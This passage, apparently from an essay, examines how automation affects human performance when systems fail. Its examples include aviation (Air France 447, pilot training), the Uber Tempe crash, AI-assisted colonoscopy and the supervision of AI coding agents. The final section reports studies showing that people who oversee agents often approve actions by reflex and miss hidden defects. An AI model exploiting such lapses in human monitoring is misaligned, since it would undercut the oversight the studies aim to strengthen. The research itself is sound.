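| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness, or knowing what the system is doing | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped people while it worked but made their performance worse when it failed. Wickens, one of the researchers, calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The evidence for the benefit is stronger than the evidence for the harm. In the nine studies of breakdowns, performance was worse with more automation in five, almost unrelated to it in three, and better in one. The result for workload fell just short of statistical significance.

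The harm seemed greatest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. A plausible explanation is that people who still choose each action have to keep up with the situation. In studies that crossed this boundary, the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six studies measured such performance.

Tau also measures how consistently performance changes, not how much it changes. Even a small decline could give −1 if it appeared in every comparison. So the total-risk formula can't use −0.34 to calculate how much more often people mishandle a breakdown.

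The participants were students in 14 of the 18 studies, and only three studies tested people with expertise in the task. The effect might be smaller in professionals, who have more skill to rely on than a student who has used a system for an hour. It might also be larger, because professionals can spend years getting used to automation that never fails.

The meta-analysis compared systems by how much they automated, not by how often they failed. It therefore supports the part of Bainbridge's argument about taking work away from people. The experiments on complacency are more relevant to the part about reliability.

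### Nuclear crews and a valve that stuck open

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that results from simple laboratory tasks would hold for skilled crews. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave too unpredictably for anyone to deduce from such data how people will perform. They preferred to build knowledge from studies of complex work.

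*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) then tested the lumberjack effect on professionals, using eight licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room. A computer system helped the crews carry out test procedures on the plant's pressure-relief equipment. Each crew worked without automated help and with three different degrees of it, and a valve failed to close in every scenario.

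More automation didn't make the crews significantly worse at dealing with the valve or reduce their workload. Their situation awareness increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying predictions from simple tasks to complex work.

Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues (2020) disputed this in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a reply in the same issue of the journal. Their most important objection is that the automation never failed. The valve stuck, but the computer system that guided the crews through the procedure kept working. A working aid should help people manage a fault, and a more capable one might help them more.

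If an engine fails while the autopilot keeps flying, the crew still has the autopilot's help in the emergency, but they lose that help if the autopilot disconnects because the speed readings disagree. Jamieson and Skraaning tested something like the engine failure, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns the loss of the automation itself, as in the disconnection.

Despite this objection, the experiment is relevant to real work, because many faults in a plant or an aircraft leave the automation running, and designers need to know whether it helps in those cases too. The result suggests that a high degree of automation doesn't leave skilled crews helpless whenever anything goes wrong.

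Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of situation awareness, in which crews rated how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. This objection is convincing, because crews could give good ratings from general knowledge of the plant alone, but to take over they need to know its present state. The crews did report feeling more out of touch as the automation did more, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports little weight because performance hadn't changed.

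Eight crews are also too few to rule out an effect. When each crew works under two conditions, an experiment of this size has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is larger than about one standard deviation of the crews' differences, so it could easily have missed a moderate decline. The repeated valve fault adds to the problem because crews who had already dealt with one stuck valve were unlikely to be surprised by the next.

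Finally, the researchers didn't measure performance in routine conditions. The lumberjack effect is the claim that automation improves performance in routine conditions but worsens it when something goes wrong, and this experiment tested only the second part.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues had conceded that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and had called the question open. In a 2021 talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens still presented the effect as the general pattern.

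The meta-analysis is the better guide to what happens when automation breaks down, because its experiments tested this, but most of its participants were novices. The nuclear study used experienced operators but tested a different kind of failure, so it shouldn't count as a refutation. It is still a good reason not to assume that the laboratory effect is as strong in a control room or a cockpit.

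Balfe's *Impact of Automation* reports results from railway signalling that also favour automation. People reported less workload with more automation, in both normal and disrupted conditions, and their performance varied least at the highest level of automation. But a disruption to the trains is not a failure of the automation, so this study has much the same limitation as the nuclear one.

In the experiments on breakdowns, people had to do the whole task by hand. An Airbus can lose only part of its automation, as it does in alternate law. Direct law is closer to the experiments, but pilots encounter it less often. Keeping some automation might make the takeover easier, or it might keep pilots from noticing how much has changed, as may have happened on Air France 447.

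### When more automation is worth the risk

A higher degree of automation can lower the total risk even if the lumberjack effect is real. Let G be the reduction in the chance of an accident on a flight where the automation works. Let L be the increase in that chance on a flight where it stops working, compared with a crew that never had it. If q is the exception rate, more automation lowers the total risk when

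q × L < (1 − q) × G.

Because q is small, this is almost the same as q < G ÷ L. Greater reliability lowers q, which makes a high degree of automation easier to justify.

Airbus's figures allow a rough calculation. Third-generation aircraft have 0.06 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights, so envelope protection on similar flights could prevent at most that many. Suppose that pilots who are used to the protection are one percentage point more likely to crash when it disappears than pilots who never had it. The most that q could be is then

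0.06 per million ÷ 0.01 = 6 per million,

or about one flight in 170,000.

Before the crash of flight 447, Air France's pilots had reported nine losses of airspeed readings in less than a year, a much higher rate than one in 170,000 flights. At one in 170,000, nine losses would take about 1.5 million flights. An aircraft that makes two long-haul flights a day makes about 700 a year, so the airline would have needed about 2,000 aircraft to make that many flights in a year.

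The calculation shows that when exceptions are that common, a small increase in the danger of each one is enough to cancel the benefit of envelope protection. Replacing the probes to make the exception rarer was therefore worth doing, even if it also gave pilots less experience of losing their speed readings. The calculation doesn't prove that envelope protection made those aircraft more dangerous. The extra danger per exception may have been far less than one percentage point, because ice in the speed probes also threatens crews who never had the protection, like the crew of the Northwest Boeing 727 in 1974.

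## Ways to prepare for failures that almost never happen

Better speed probes made one failure rarer, but crews still have to prepare for the failures that remain. The right preparation depends on what a crew is likely to struggle with. Hand flying may keep a pilot's control skills fresh, for example, but it won't help much if nobody has noticed the fault.

### Hand flying on ordinary flights

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. "If this suggestion is laughable," she added, "then simulator practice must be provided." At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual on their own initiative.

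Regulators have given similar advice. According to Leonidov, the FAA stressed in 2013 that pilots need opportunities to fly by hand, and a 2017 safety alert encouraged them to disconnect the autopilot as often as was safe and practical. EASA recommended in 2013 that every pilot's recurrent training include hand flying. In 2022 the FAA published broader guidance on flightpath management, which covers hand flying, use of automation and monitoring together.

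None of this advice is binding. Airline pilots in Europe and the United States have to pass regular proficiency checks, but Leonidov writes that the rules don't require them to fly by hand more often than once a year. Examiners also don't consistently assess hand flying separately from managing the automation.

Ordinary flights give some pilots very little practice at flying by hand. Suppose a pilot flies by hand for ten minutes around each landing. The long-haul captains in Haslbeck and colleagues' simulator study, who averaged 3.4 landings in 30 days, would get 34 minutes a month. The short-haul first officers would get almost three hours. The pilot flying Air France 447 had made one landing in the previous 30 days, so he would have had ten minutes.

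All of that practice would be at low altitude and in normal law. Airliners normally cruise on autopilot above 29,000 feet, where aircraft may pass only 1,000 feet above or below one another. Pilots therefore have to learn high-altitude handling in a simulator.

Hand flying with passengers on board also carries some risk. The crew whose A321 struck its tail at East Midlands had chosen to fly the approach by hand. Suppose regular practice makes pilots five percentage points less likely to mishandle an exception that occurs once in 100,000 flights. It then prevents

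5% × 1/100,000 = 1 accident in 2 million flights.

Practising for a rare failure does more harm than good if it causes more accidents than it prevents and they are equally serious. The acceptable risk is smaller when failures are rarer, because practice can then prevent fewer accidents. This is a reason for pilots to practise in good weather at quiet airports and to do the harder exercises in a simulator.

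### Recovering from upsets

An upset is an unintended and extreme attitude or speed. Leonidov reports that since 2019 pilots have had to train in preventing and recovering from upsets, both when they qualify on a new type of aircraft and in recurrent training. The FAA had paid more attention to hand flying after several accidents, including the 2009 crash of a DHC-8 turboprop near Buffalo, New York, in which the pilot made the wrong control inputs during a stall. US airline pilots now also have to use a simulator to practise full stalls and hand flying with unreliable airspeed readings.

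After Air France 447 crashed, BEA issued 41 safety recommendations, many of them on training, simulators and cockpit design. It asked regulators to require regular practice in stall recovery, including at high altitude. The new rules reverse the Airbus manual's earlier position that flight envelope protection could substitute for such training.

Accident counts may take many years to show whether the training works. Suppose training cuts fatal loss-of-control accidents from two a year to one. Over five years, the expected number falls from ten to five. But even if training had no effect, there would be about a 7% chance of five or fewer accidents. Airlines also introduced newer aircraft over the same years, which could also explain a fall in the accident rate.

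The cost of training depends partly on the simulator. Bainbridge thought a very primitive simulator could teach people how a process generally behaves, but that they needed a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Halldale's *EASA Announces 'The Most Significant Evolution of Flight Simulation Qualification in Europe'* reports that EASA is overhauling its simulator rules to match each training task to a suitable device. Airlines could then teach diagnosis on cheaper equipment and save full simulators for handling. For stalls, a cheap device could be worse than none if it teaches pilots to expect the wrong response from the aircraft.

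### Practising without knowing what will fail

Pilots can learn an emergency drill well and still struggle when the emergency surprises them. In 2018 a Dutch team, including researchers from the earlier experiment on expected and unexpected stalls, tested whether less predictable practice would help.

In a simulator study, researchers divided 20 airline pilots into two groups of ten, mostly at random, but moved three to balance the groups' experience. The simulator had a jet-style cockpit but handled like a Piper Seneca, a light aircraft with two propellers. Both groups practised 14 short runs involving an engine or rudder failure and spent about 30 minutes flying.

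One group knew in advance what would fail and how to respond, and practised each problem repeatedly before moving on to the next. The researchers told the other group only that something would go wrong, and explained the failure after the first of every two runs. For this group, they also mixed the types of failure and varied the wind, the timing and the side of the aircraft affected.

In the main test, all the pilots took off from an unfamiliar runway and had to fly a circuit and land. The right engine gradually lost more than half its thrust, and later the rudder lost 80% of its effectiveness. The pilots had practised handling both kinds of failure, but not together and not through to a landing.

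The combination was dangerous because uneven thrust makes this aircraft roll and turn, and below about 80 knots the control surfaces may be too weak to counter this. A pilot could keep the speed up, descend steeply with little throttle, or reduce thrust on the good engine. Adding thrust at low speed made the problem worse.

| Result | Unpredictable practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
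| Landed elsewhere | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lost control in flight | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the last part of the flight with helpful uneven throttle settings | 46% | 18% |
| Surprise, as pilots rated it from 1 to 5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Understanding, as pilots rated it from 1 to 5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

If the type of practice made no difference, a gap this large in successful landings would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The groups identified the failures about equally fast, so the advantage seems to have come from knowing how to respond.

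The researchers also surprised both groups with a different fault, an airspeed reading that fell one knot further below the true speed every second after take-off. Pilots who identified this fault took about two minutes on average to do so, and the groups did not differ significantly. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it provides no evidence that varied practice with engines and rudders prepares pilots for unreliable airspeed. For that, they probably need to practise varied airspeed failures, including some at cruising altitude with alarms and a change of control law.

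The tests came soon after the practice, so the experiment didn't measure whether the benefit lasts until a failure years later. The aircraft was also unfamiliar to the pilots. Still, the unpredictable practice needed no extra flying time, so it would be easy to try. Pilots in that group took longer to identify failures during practice, so instructors who judge a session by how smoothly it goes might prefer the less effective method.

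Bainbridge had recommended something similar, using simulators for unlikely events that the trainer knows about but the trainee doesn't. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

One general strategy is to teach pilots a short routine for recovering from startle and surprise. *Startle Effect Management*, by Field, Boland and colleagues, describes a simple technique that the Dutch aerospace centre NLR and the airline KLM developed for EASA, along with a training session. In another routine, pilots relax and take a deep breath, call out the basic flight readings, form a hypothesis about the problem, and then make a plan and carry it out.

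Such a routine takes several seconds, and a pilot may have to steady the aircraft first. On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected 46 seconds before the long stall warning began. The crew had time to call out the attitude and altitude, which might have drawn their attention to the climb. On Qantas 72, the dive injured people before any routine could have helped.

### Alarms and active monitoring

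Bainbridge thought nobody could spend hours watching effectively for unlikely faults, so alarms had to detect them. Because someone must then notice if an alarm fails, she proposed "alarms on alarms" where necessary. She also warned that too many flashing lights would confuse operators.

Good alarms are harder to build for rarer failures. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 flights and its alarm always detects it, but also goes off falsely once in 10,000 flights. A million flights will produce 10 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 9% of the alarms will be real. If engineers make the failure ten times rarer without improving the alarm, only about 1% will be real. Pilots may then learn to doubt the alarm, even though it detects every failure.

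Another approach is to give people a task while they monitor. Many plants required operators to keep a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Casner and colleagues saw a similar problem in their 747 simulator, where four pilots read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. A better task would make the pilot use the reading, for example to predict the aircraft's altitude at the next waypoint and then check the prediction.

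Displays can help by showing what a reading should be, but Bainbridge argued that people won't look at them if they think the computer almost never fails. If the computer can calculate the correct value, it can usually compare that value with the actual reading and raise an alarm itself. People are then more useful for judging whether the automation's overall plan makes sense.

### False weapons in real luggage

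Airport screeners look for weapons that almost no passenger carries, which exposes them to the prevalence effect. Some X-ray machines therefore run software that occasionally inserts a fake weapon into the image of a real bag. When the screener presses a button to report the weapon, the software reveals that it was fake. If the screener misses it, the software reports the miss. Supervisors can use the results to see who needs more training.

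Signal detection theory shows why adding artificial weapons could help. Suppose one bag in a million contains a real weapon, and a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. With evidence as clear as in the earlier examples, an ideal observer would miss 99.9% of real weapons. If the software adds an artificial weapon to one bag in 100, and the observer treats finding it as being as important as finding a real one, the observer would miss about 51% of real weapons but would also stop about one harmless bag in 800. The benefit depends on screeners being unable to tell artificial weapons from real ones.

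The artificial weapons also have to resemble the real threats. Wolfe and colleagues found that people who often saw some types of target still missed the rarest type half the time. So a screener who sees many artificial knives might still miss a bomb.

People often proposed raising the signal rate artificially to keep operators alert. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to do this by making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

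Her objection applies less to artificial weapons, because the X-ray machine still works. The software adds a test case for the screener to find, and a miss does no harm. Screeners get feedback at once, so they have no reason to conclude that the machine is unreliable. They also respond to real and artificial weapons the same way at first, so they don't have to guess which they are seeing.

Testing pilots with a false airspeed reading on a real flight would be dangerous, because they use that reading to fly. They might respond in a harmful way, or later dismiss a real fault as another test. Airlines can insert such faults safely in a simulator. They could also show pilots recorded instrument displays on a tablet and ask which ones contain a fault, although this practice might not carry over to a busy cockpit.

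### Failing obviously or failing gradually

Automation can hide a developing fault by correcting for it. If a pipe slowly clogs, for example, a controller can open a valve wider and wider to hold the flow steady. The operator sees a normal flow until the valve is fully open, and by then there may be little time to act. On the A320 near Perpignan, the automatic trim compensated for the falling speed until the trim stopped working.

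Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously". She wanted them to monitor for unusual movements that might reveal a hidden fault. She also rejected "graceful degradation", a gradual loss of performance, as a goal for computers because it can make a failure harder to notice, although engineers listed it among the strengths of people.

Fly-by-wire aircraft lose functions gradually, through successive control laws. If every fault sent the aircraft straight to direct law, the change would be more obvious, but pilots would lose help that still worked and the aircraft would be harder to fly. Keeping the remaining functions is usually better. The danger is that the aircraft can still feel normal after losing some functions, as it does in pitch in alternate law.

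Designers can reduce this conflict by removing functions gradually but telling pilots clearly what has changed with each loss. The monitoring pilot on Air France 447 mentioned alternate law within seconds, yet neither pilot acted as if the aircraft could now stall. Telling them that it could stall might have been more useful than naming the control law. They would still have had to notice that message among others, so designers also need to decide which messages can wait.

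### Measuring speed without the speed probes

When the speed probes fail, computers can estimate airspeed from the angle of attack. A wing's lift depends on its speed through the air and the angle at which it meets it:

nW = ½ρV²SC,

where n is the load factor, W the aircraft's weight, ρ the air density, V the speed and S the wing area. C is the lift coefficient, which increases with the angle of attack until the wing nears a stall. Rearranging gives

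V = √(2nW ÷ ρSC).

Airspeed displays are scaled to the density of air at sea level, so ρ can be treated as a constant. The computers then need the aircraft's weight, load factor, angle of attack and flap position. A 10% error in the weight changes the estimated speed by only about 5%, because speed varies with the square root of weight. At high speed, the air's compressibility also affects C, so the calculation needs a further correction.

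Airbus's Backup Speed Scale uses this principle. It replaces the usual speed numbers with coloured bands, and the pilot keeps the aircraft in the green one. To use the original version, crews first had to switch off all three air data sources. Airbus also told them not to use it above 25,000 feet, so it wasn't designed for a failure at 35,000 feet like the one on Air France 447. Later systems can calculate a numerical backup speed.

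The backup display is valuable because ice crystals that clog the speed probes don't usually disable the angle-of-attack sensors. But those sensors can freeze too, as they did near Perpignan, and the unit that passes on their readings can send false values, as one did on Qantas 72. Pilots also have to look at the display and believe it. The Air France crew had more than half a minute of correct speeds while the aircraft was stalling, so a backup display might not have saved them by then. It would have been more useful at the start, if it had kept them from losing all trust in their speed readings.

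BEA also asked regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display. This would show a stall directly, so pilots would not have to infer it from speed and attitude. Pilots would need training to use it, since a display they ignored on every normal flight would help little in an emergency.

### Automating the exception as well

Some failures happen too fast for any of these remedies. For those that develop within seconds and without warning, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process. For somewhat slower failures, operators could "buy time" with a response they had practised until they could do it without thinking. If the response took too many actions, the machine could do some of them.

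Automatic responses can work because they don't depend on a pilot overcoming surprise, finding an explanation or remembering a drill. The JetBlue A320's autopilot, for example, corrected the aircraft's pitch-down in 2025. Automatic responses suit failures that engineers can define precisely, that sensors can detect reliably and that always call for the same action. Loss of cabin pressure comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, although the aircraft still has to avoid mountains and other traffic during the emergency descent.

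Automation can also help people think during an emergency. Bainbridge describes a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots dealing with a problem in the aircraft reported planning more deeply with the autopilot on. The researchers suggested that the autopilot freed them from steering. When the conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, pilots reported planning less deeply with the autopilot on, presumably because it was dealing with those conditions.

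Every automatic response can also act when it shouldn't. Stall protection is an automated response to an exception, and it caused the dive on Qantas 72 because it received false data. Let e be the rate of the original exception and m the chance that a crew mishandles it. Suppose an automatic response deals with a share r of these exceptions, and crews mishandle the rest with probability M. If it also acts falsely at a rate f, and each false action causes an accident with probability h, it lowers the total risk when

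e(1 − r)M + fh < em.

Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 flights and crews mishandle it 10% of the time, a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 per flight. Now suppose an automatic response handles 99% of these failures, but crews mishandle half of the rest. If the response also acts falsely once in a million flights, and 10% of its false actions cause an accident, the total risk falls to about 1 in 6,700,000. If it acts falsely once in 100,000 flights, the total risk is slightly higher than without it. For a very rare failure, false actions must therefore be even rarer than the failure itself, unless they are nearly harmless.

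Crews also have fewer and stranger exceptions to handle, and get even less practice. Total risk can still fall, but that does not show that the crew is no longer needed.

### One pilot awake and one asleep

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights would need fewer pilots. EASA calls this extended minimum-crew operations, and it is a step towards having only one pilot for the whole flight.

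EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace centres to study letting one pilot fly alone while the other rests. The concept they examined has solo periods of up to 150 minutes, including the time the resting pilot needs to wake up and get a briefing. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) combine results from reviews of earlier research, interviews, a large survey of pilots, and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. They conclude that nobody can currently show that this arrangement would be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls.

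The study shows which parts of an exception automation could handle, and what would remain.

| Event while one pilot sleeps | Automatic response | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of cabin pressure | Begins an emergency descent | Both pilots have to put on oxygen masks, perhaps within 15 seconds |
| Another aircraft on a collision course | Flies the avoidance manoeuvre | The lone pilot has to understand an unexpected movement and monitor it |
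| The pilot at the controls falls ill | Keeps the aircraft stable and wakes the other pilot | A person who has just woken up has to take over |
| A complex system failure | Prompts each step of the procedure | The lone pilot has to make decisions that no colleague can check |

A person can be groggy and think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking, but the whole emergency on Air France 447 lasted four minutes and 23 seconds. The A320 experiment found no effect of grogginess on how crews handled an engine fire. However, few pilots took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. Crews also reported difficulty working together again after one pilot had slept.

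The lone pilot may not be very alert either. In the same experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Manufacturers propose systems that monitor the pilot's condition, but Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every kind of impairment. In an older simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice a colleague's subtle impairment. A system could also ask the pilot to respond at intervals, as some trains do, but a pilot who is awake enough to respond may still not have understood the flight instruments.

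The second pilot also catches mistakes. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot working alone made an error when choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the other pilot returned. Software can check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found nothing that could replace a colleague's judgement in every situation.

The A350 experiment also suggested that a lone pilot could complete the recovery from a complex failure only if the autopilot kept working. Unreliable airspeed is an especially important failure to test because it can disconnect the autopilot at the start. The final report mentions unreliable air data as a separate scenario but doesn't discuss it under its own heading.

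Failing to show that an operation is equally safe doesn't prove it is more dangerous. Nobody could judge how well several planned systems would work, because manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of them. Pilots also already fly alone while a colleague takes a controlled rest, but those rests last at most 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of recovery, and the resting pilot normally stays in the cockpit.

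IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, argues that automation can make two pilots safer but can't replace one of them without reducing safety. Its members' jobs are at stake, but the EASA study supports its concerns about fatigue and incapacitation. The study gives less support to the claim that no future system could overcome these problems.

National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* reports that in September 2026 the FAA stopped issuing exemptions that let one pilot fly certain business jets designed for two. Flown by one pilot, these jets had about twice the accident rate of other small Citations flown by one pilot. Because both groups had only one pilot, the comparison can't show how much a second pilot helps. The FAA also found incomplete training records and falsified checks, which shows how a safeguard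 that depends on training can weaken unnoticed.

*EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. After the study, EASA said it would first focus on new cockpit technology for flights with two pilots. This equipment could reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness, but regulators would need proof that it improved safety before they considered removing a pilot.

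This order keeps the second pilot as a backup while engineers learn how the equipment fails. It will produce useful evidence only if airlines also record each time the second pilot catches a problem the equipment missed. Otherwise, a long run of safe flights could make the equipment look ready to replace the second pilot, even though that pilot had been correcting its mistakes.

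## The same problem in driving, medicine and AI supervision

Aviation regulators have so far kept two pilots at the controls. Uber, by contrast, cut back to one safety driver in each of its self-driving test cars less than five months before one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, according to Fortune (2019).

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system was following a test route. One operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what happened next, and Smart Cities Dive and the article *Blind Spot* summarize it.

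| Time before impact | What the car did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detected a woman walking a bicycle across the road |
| Next 4 seconds | Kept changing its classification of her, and restarted its tracking each time |
| 1.5 seconds | Planned to steer around her as if she were standing still |
| 1.2 seconds | Recognised that a collision was imminent |
| 0.2 seconds | Alerted the operator, who grabbed the wheel |

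Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically. The Volvo's own emergency braking didn't work while the computer was driving, so the operator was the only backup. Bus & Motorcoach News quotes the NTSB's finding that she was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone.

The car was travelling at about 40 miles per hour, or 17.9 metres per second. At that speed, it was about 100 metres from the pedestrian when it detected her and less than four metres away when it alerted the operator. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs

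17.9 × 1.5 + 17.9² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 50 metres

to stop. So a driver who was watching the road could probably have stopped in time, provided the pedestrian was visible from that far away. A driver who waited for the alert had no chance.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. "Complacency" is the right word here, because anyone responsible for a car at 40 miles per hour should hardly look away at all.

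The Uber crash is weaker evidence that rare failures are the dangerous ones. Uber's system was still in development and failed too often to run without a safety driver. The NTSB found that the operator had been in charge for only about 19 minutes, so a long watch can't explain her inattention either. The crash fits better with Wiener and Curry's idea that equipment of intermediate reliability causes the most trouble. But we can't tell from a single crash how often Uber's other operators took over successfully.

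### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Uber's operator got no warning that she was needed until it was too late. A doctor working with the AI switched off knows from the start that they have to work without it, so any drop in their performance must have a cause other than a late warning.

In a colonoscopy, a specialist passes a camera through the patient's colon to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how specialists who regularly used such a tool performed without it. The study used records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI at the end of 2021. From then on, according to The Hospitalist, the centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without AI.

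The researchers compared more than 1,400 colonoscopies done without AI, some from before the specialists' exposure to AI and some from after. The specialists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before exposure and 22.4% after, a drop of 6 percentage points. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, including the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after exposure to AI.

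The main objection is that the study was observational. Random assignment prevented the specialists from saving the AI for difficult patients and handling the easy ones unaided. But nobody randomly chose which centres got AI, and the researchers had no comparison group of centres without it. A change in workload, staff or patients at about the same time could explain some or all of the drop.

Detection fell more in centres that had started with higher rates. The researchers took this to mean that even highly skilled specialists can be affected. Chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre with an unusually high rate has probably been a little lucky, and its rate will tend to fall. But this wouldn't explain the drop across all four centres.

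If AI did cause the drop, lack of practice probably wasn't the reason, because the specialists still regularly did colonoscopies without AI and the rate fell within months. They may have changed how they looked at the screen, perhaps by waiting for the software to point things out. Romańczyk told Fortune that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance on AI (Rogelberg, 2025). Researchers could test this by withdrawing the AI for a few weeks. A quick recovery in the rate would suggest a change of habit, and a slow one would suggest a loss of skill.

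Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025) notes that many trials have found higher detection rates with AI. A centre where the AI is nearly always on could therefore find more adenomas overall, even if its specialists do worse on the few days it is off.

### Watching an AI agent at work

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and take actions such as running commands, opening files or installing other programs. A developer can approve each action in advance, but there are other ways to supervise an agent. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, distinguish steering an agent, monitoring it live and auditing its work afterwards.

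In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic analysed how people use its agent, Claude Code. At the time, users had to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between one instruction and the next), compared with 5% for new users.

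Anthropic concludes that experienced users may still be supervising, even though they no longer approve routine steps one by one. On this reading, they watch for the moments when they are needed, much as an experienced pilot lets the autopilot fly but monitors the flight path.

That is plausible, but the interruptions don't prove it. Someone who approves every action can simply refuse a bad one and has little need to interrupt, so interruptions should rise when approvals stop, even if the person pays no more attention than before. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with mistakes. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while others came because the agent was slow or the user wanted to do the next step personally. If that share is the same for everyone, experienced users corrected or informed the agent in

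9% × 32% ≈ 3%

of turns. Nobody knows in how many turns it needed correcting. And people who found the agent unreliable may have given up long before 750 sessions, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group.

A better test is to show people a known danger and see whether they notice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a study with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

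Molloy and Parasuraman's participants were also less likely to catch a failure late in a session. The testers' performance may have dropped because they were tired, or because they had seen dozens of harmless requests and expected another. The study can't show which. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so they may have taken less care than they would at work. Anthropic had an interest in showing that people do badly, because it used the result to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated check.

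In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex, but a perfect supervisor would also approve 97% if 97% of the requests were harmless. The same users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. They evidently object when a question seems worth their time, which supports targeted supervision. But a bad plan can also be easier to recognise than a bad command.

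Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found the same uneven attention. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code afterwards can't make up for this, because a command can delete data or a file can expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without looking closely more often than those who didn't, though they may have been heavier users. The survey can't show cause and effect, and it relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits.

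Even people who check carefully can check the wrong thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people as they oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They missed many more defects in some tasks than in others, but were about equally confident in all of them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display that showed the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but no more accurate.

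Experienced users probably do supervise more selectively, but there is much less evidence that they select well. To show that, researchers would have to insert the same errors into the work of new and experienced users and compare how many each group catches.

### When the AI makes fewer mistakes

Unlike these studies, *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) varied how often the AI was wrong. Participants looked at 120 images of scattered letter shapes and judged whether each contained a perfectly formed T. A simulated AI drew a box around anything it identified as a T. The main experiment divided 208 people into six groups, and the AI was right between 50% and 95% of the time, depending on the group.

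People made fewer mistakes overall with a more accurate AI. When the AI boxed a shape in an image without a T, they could see the error just by looking inside the box. Almost everyone did so with the less accurate versions, but, as Bainbridge's argument predicts, people working with the 95% version accepted significantly more of these false boxes than those with the 50% version.

People did worse still when the AI overlooked a T. They found fewer than 70% of these Ts at every level of accuracy, while a separate group working without AI found about 74% of all Ts. Simply having an assistant seems to have made people search less thoroughly.

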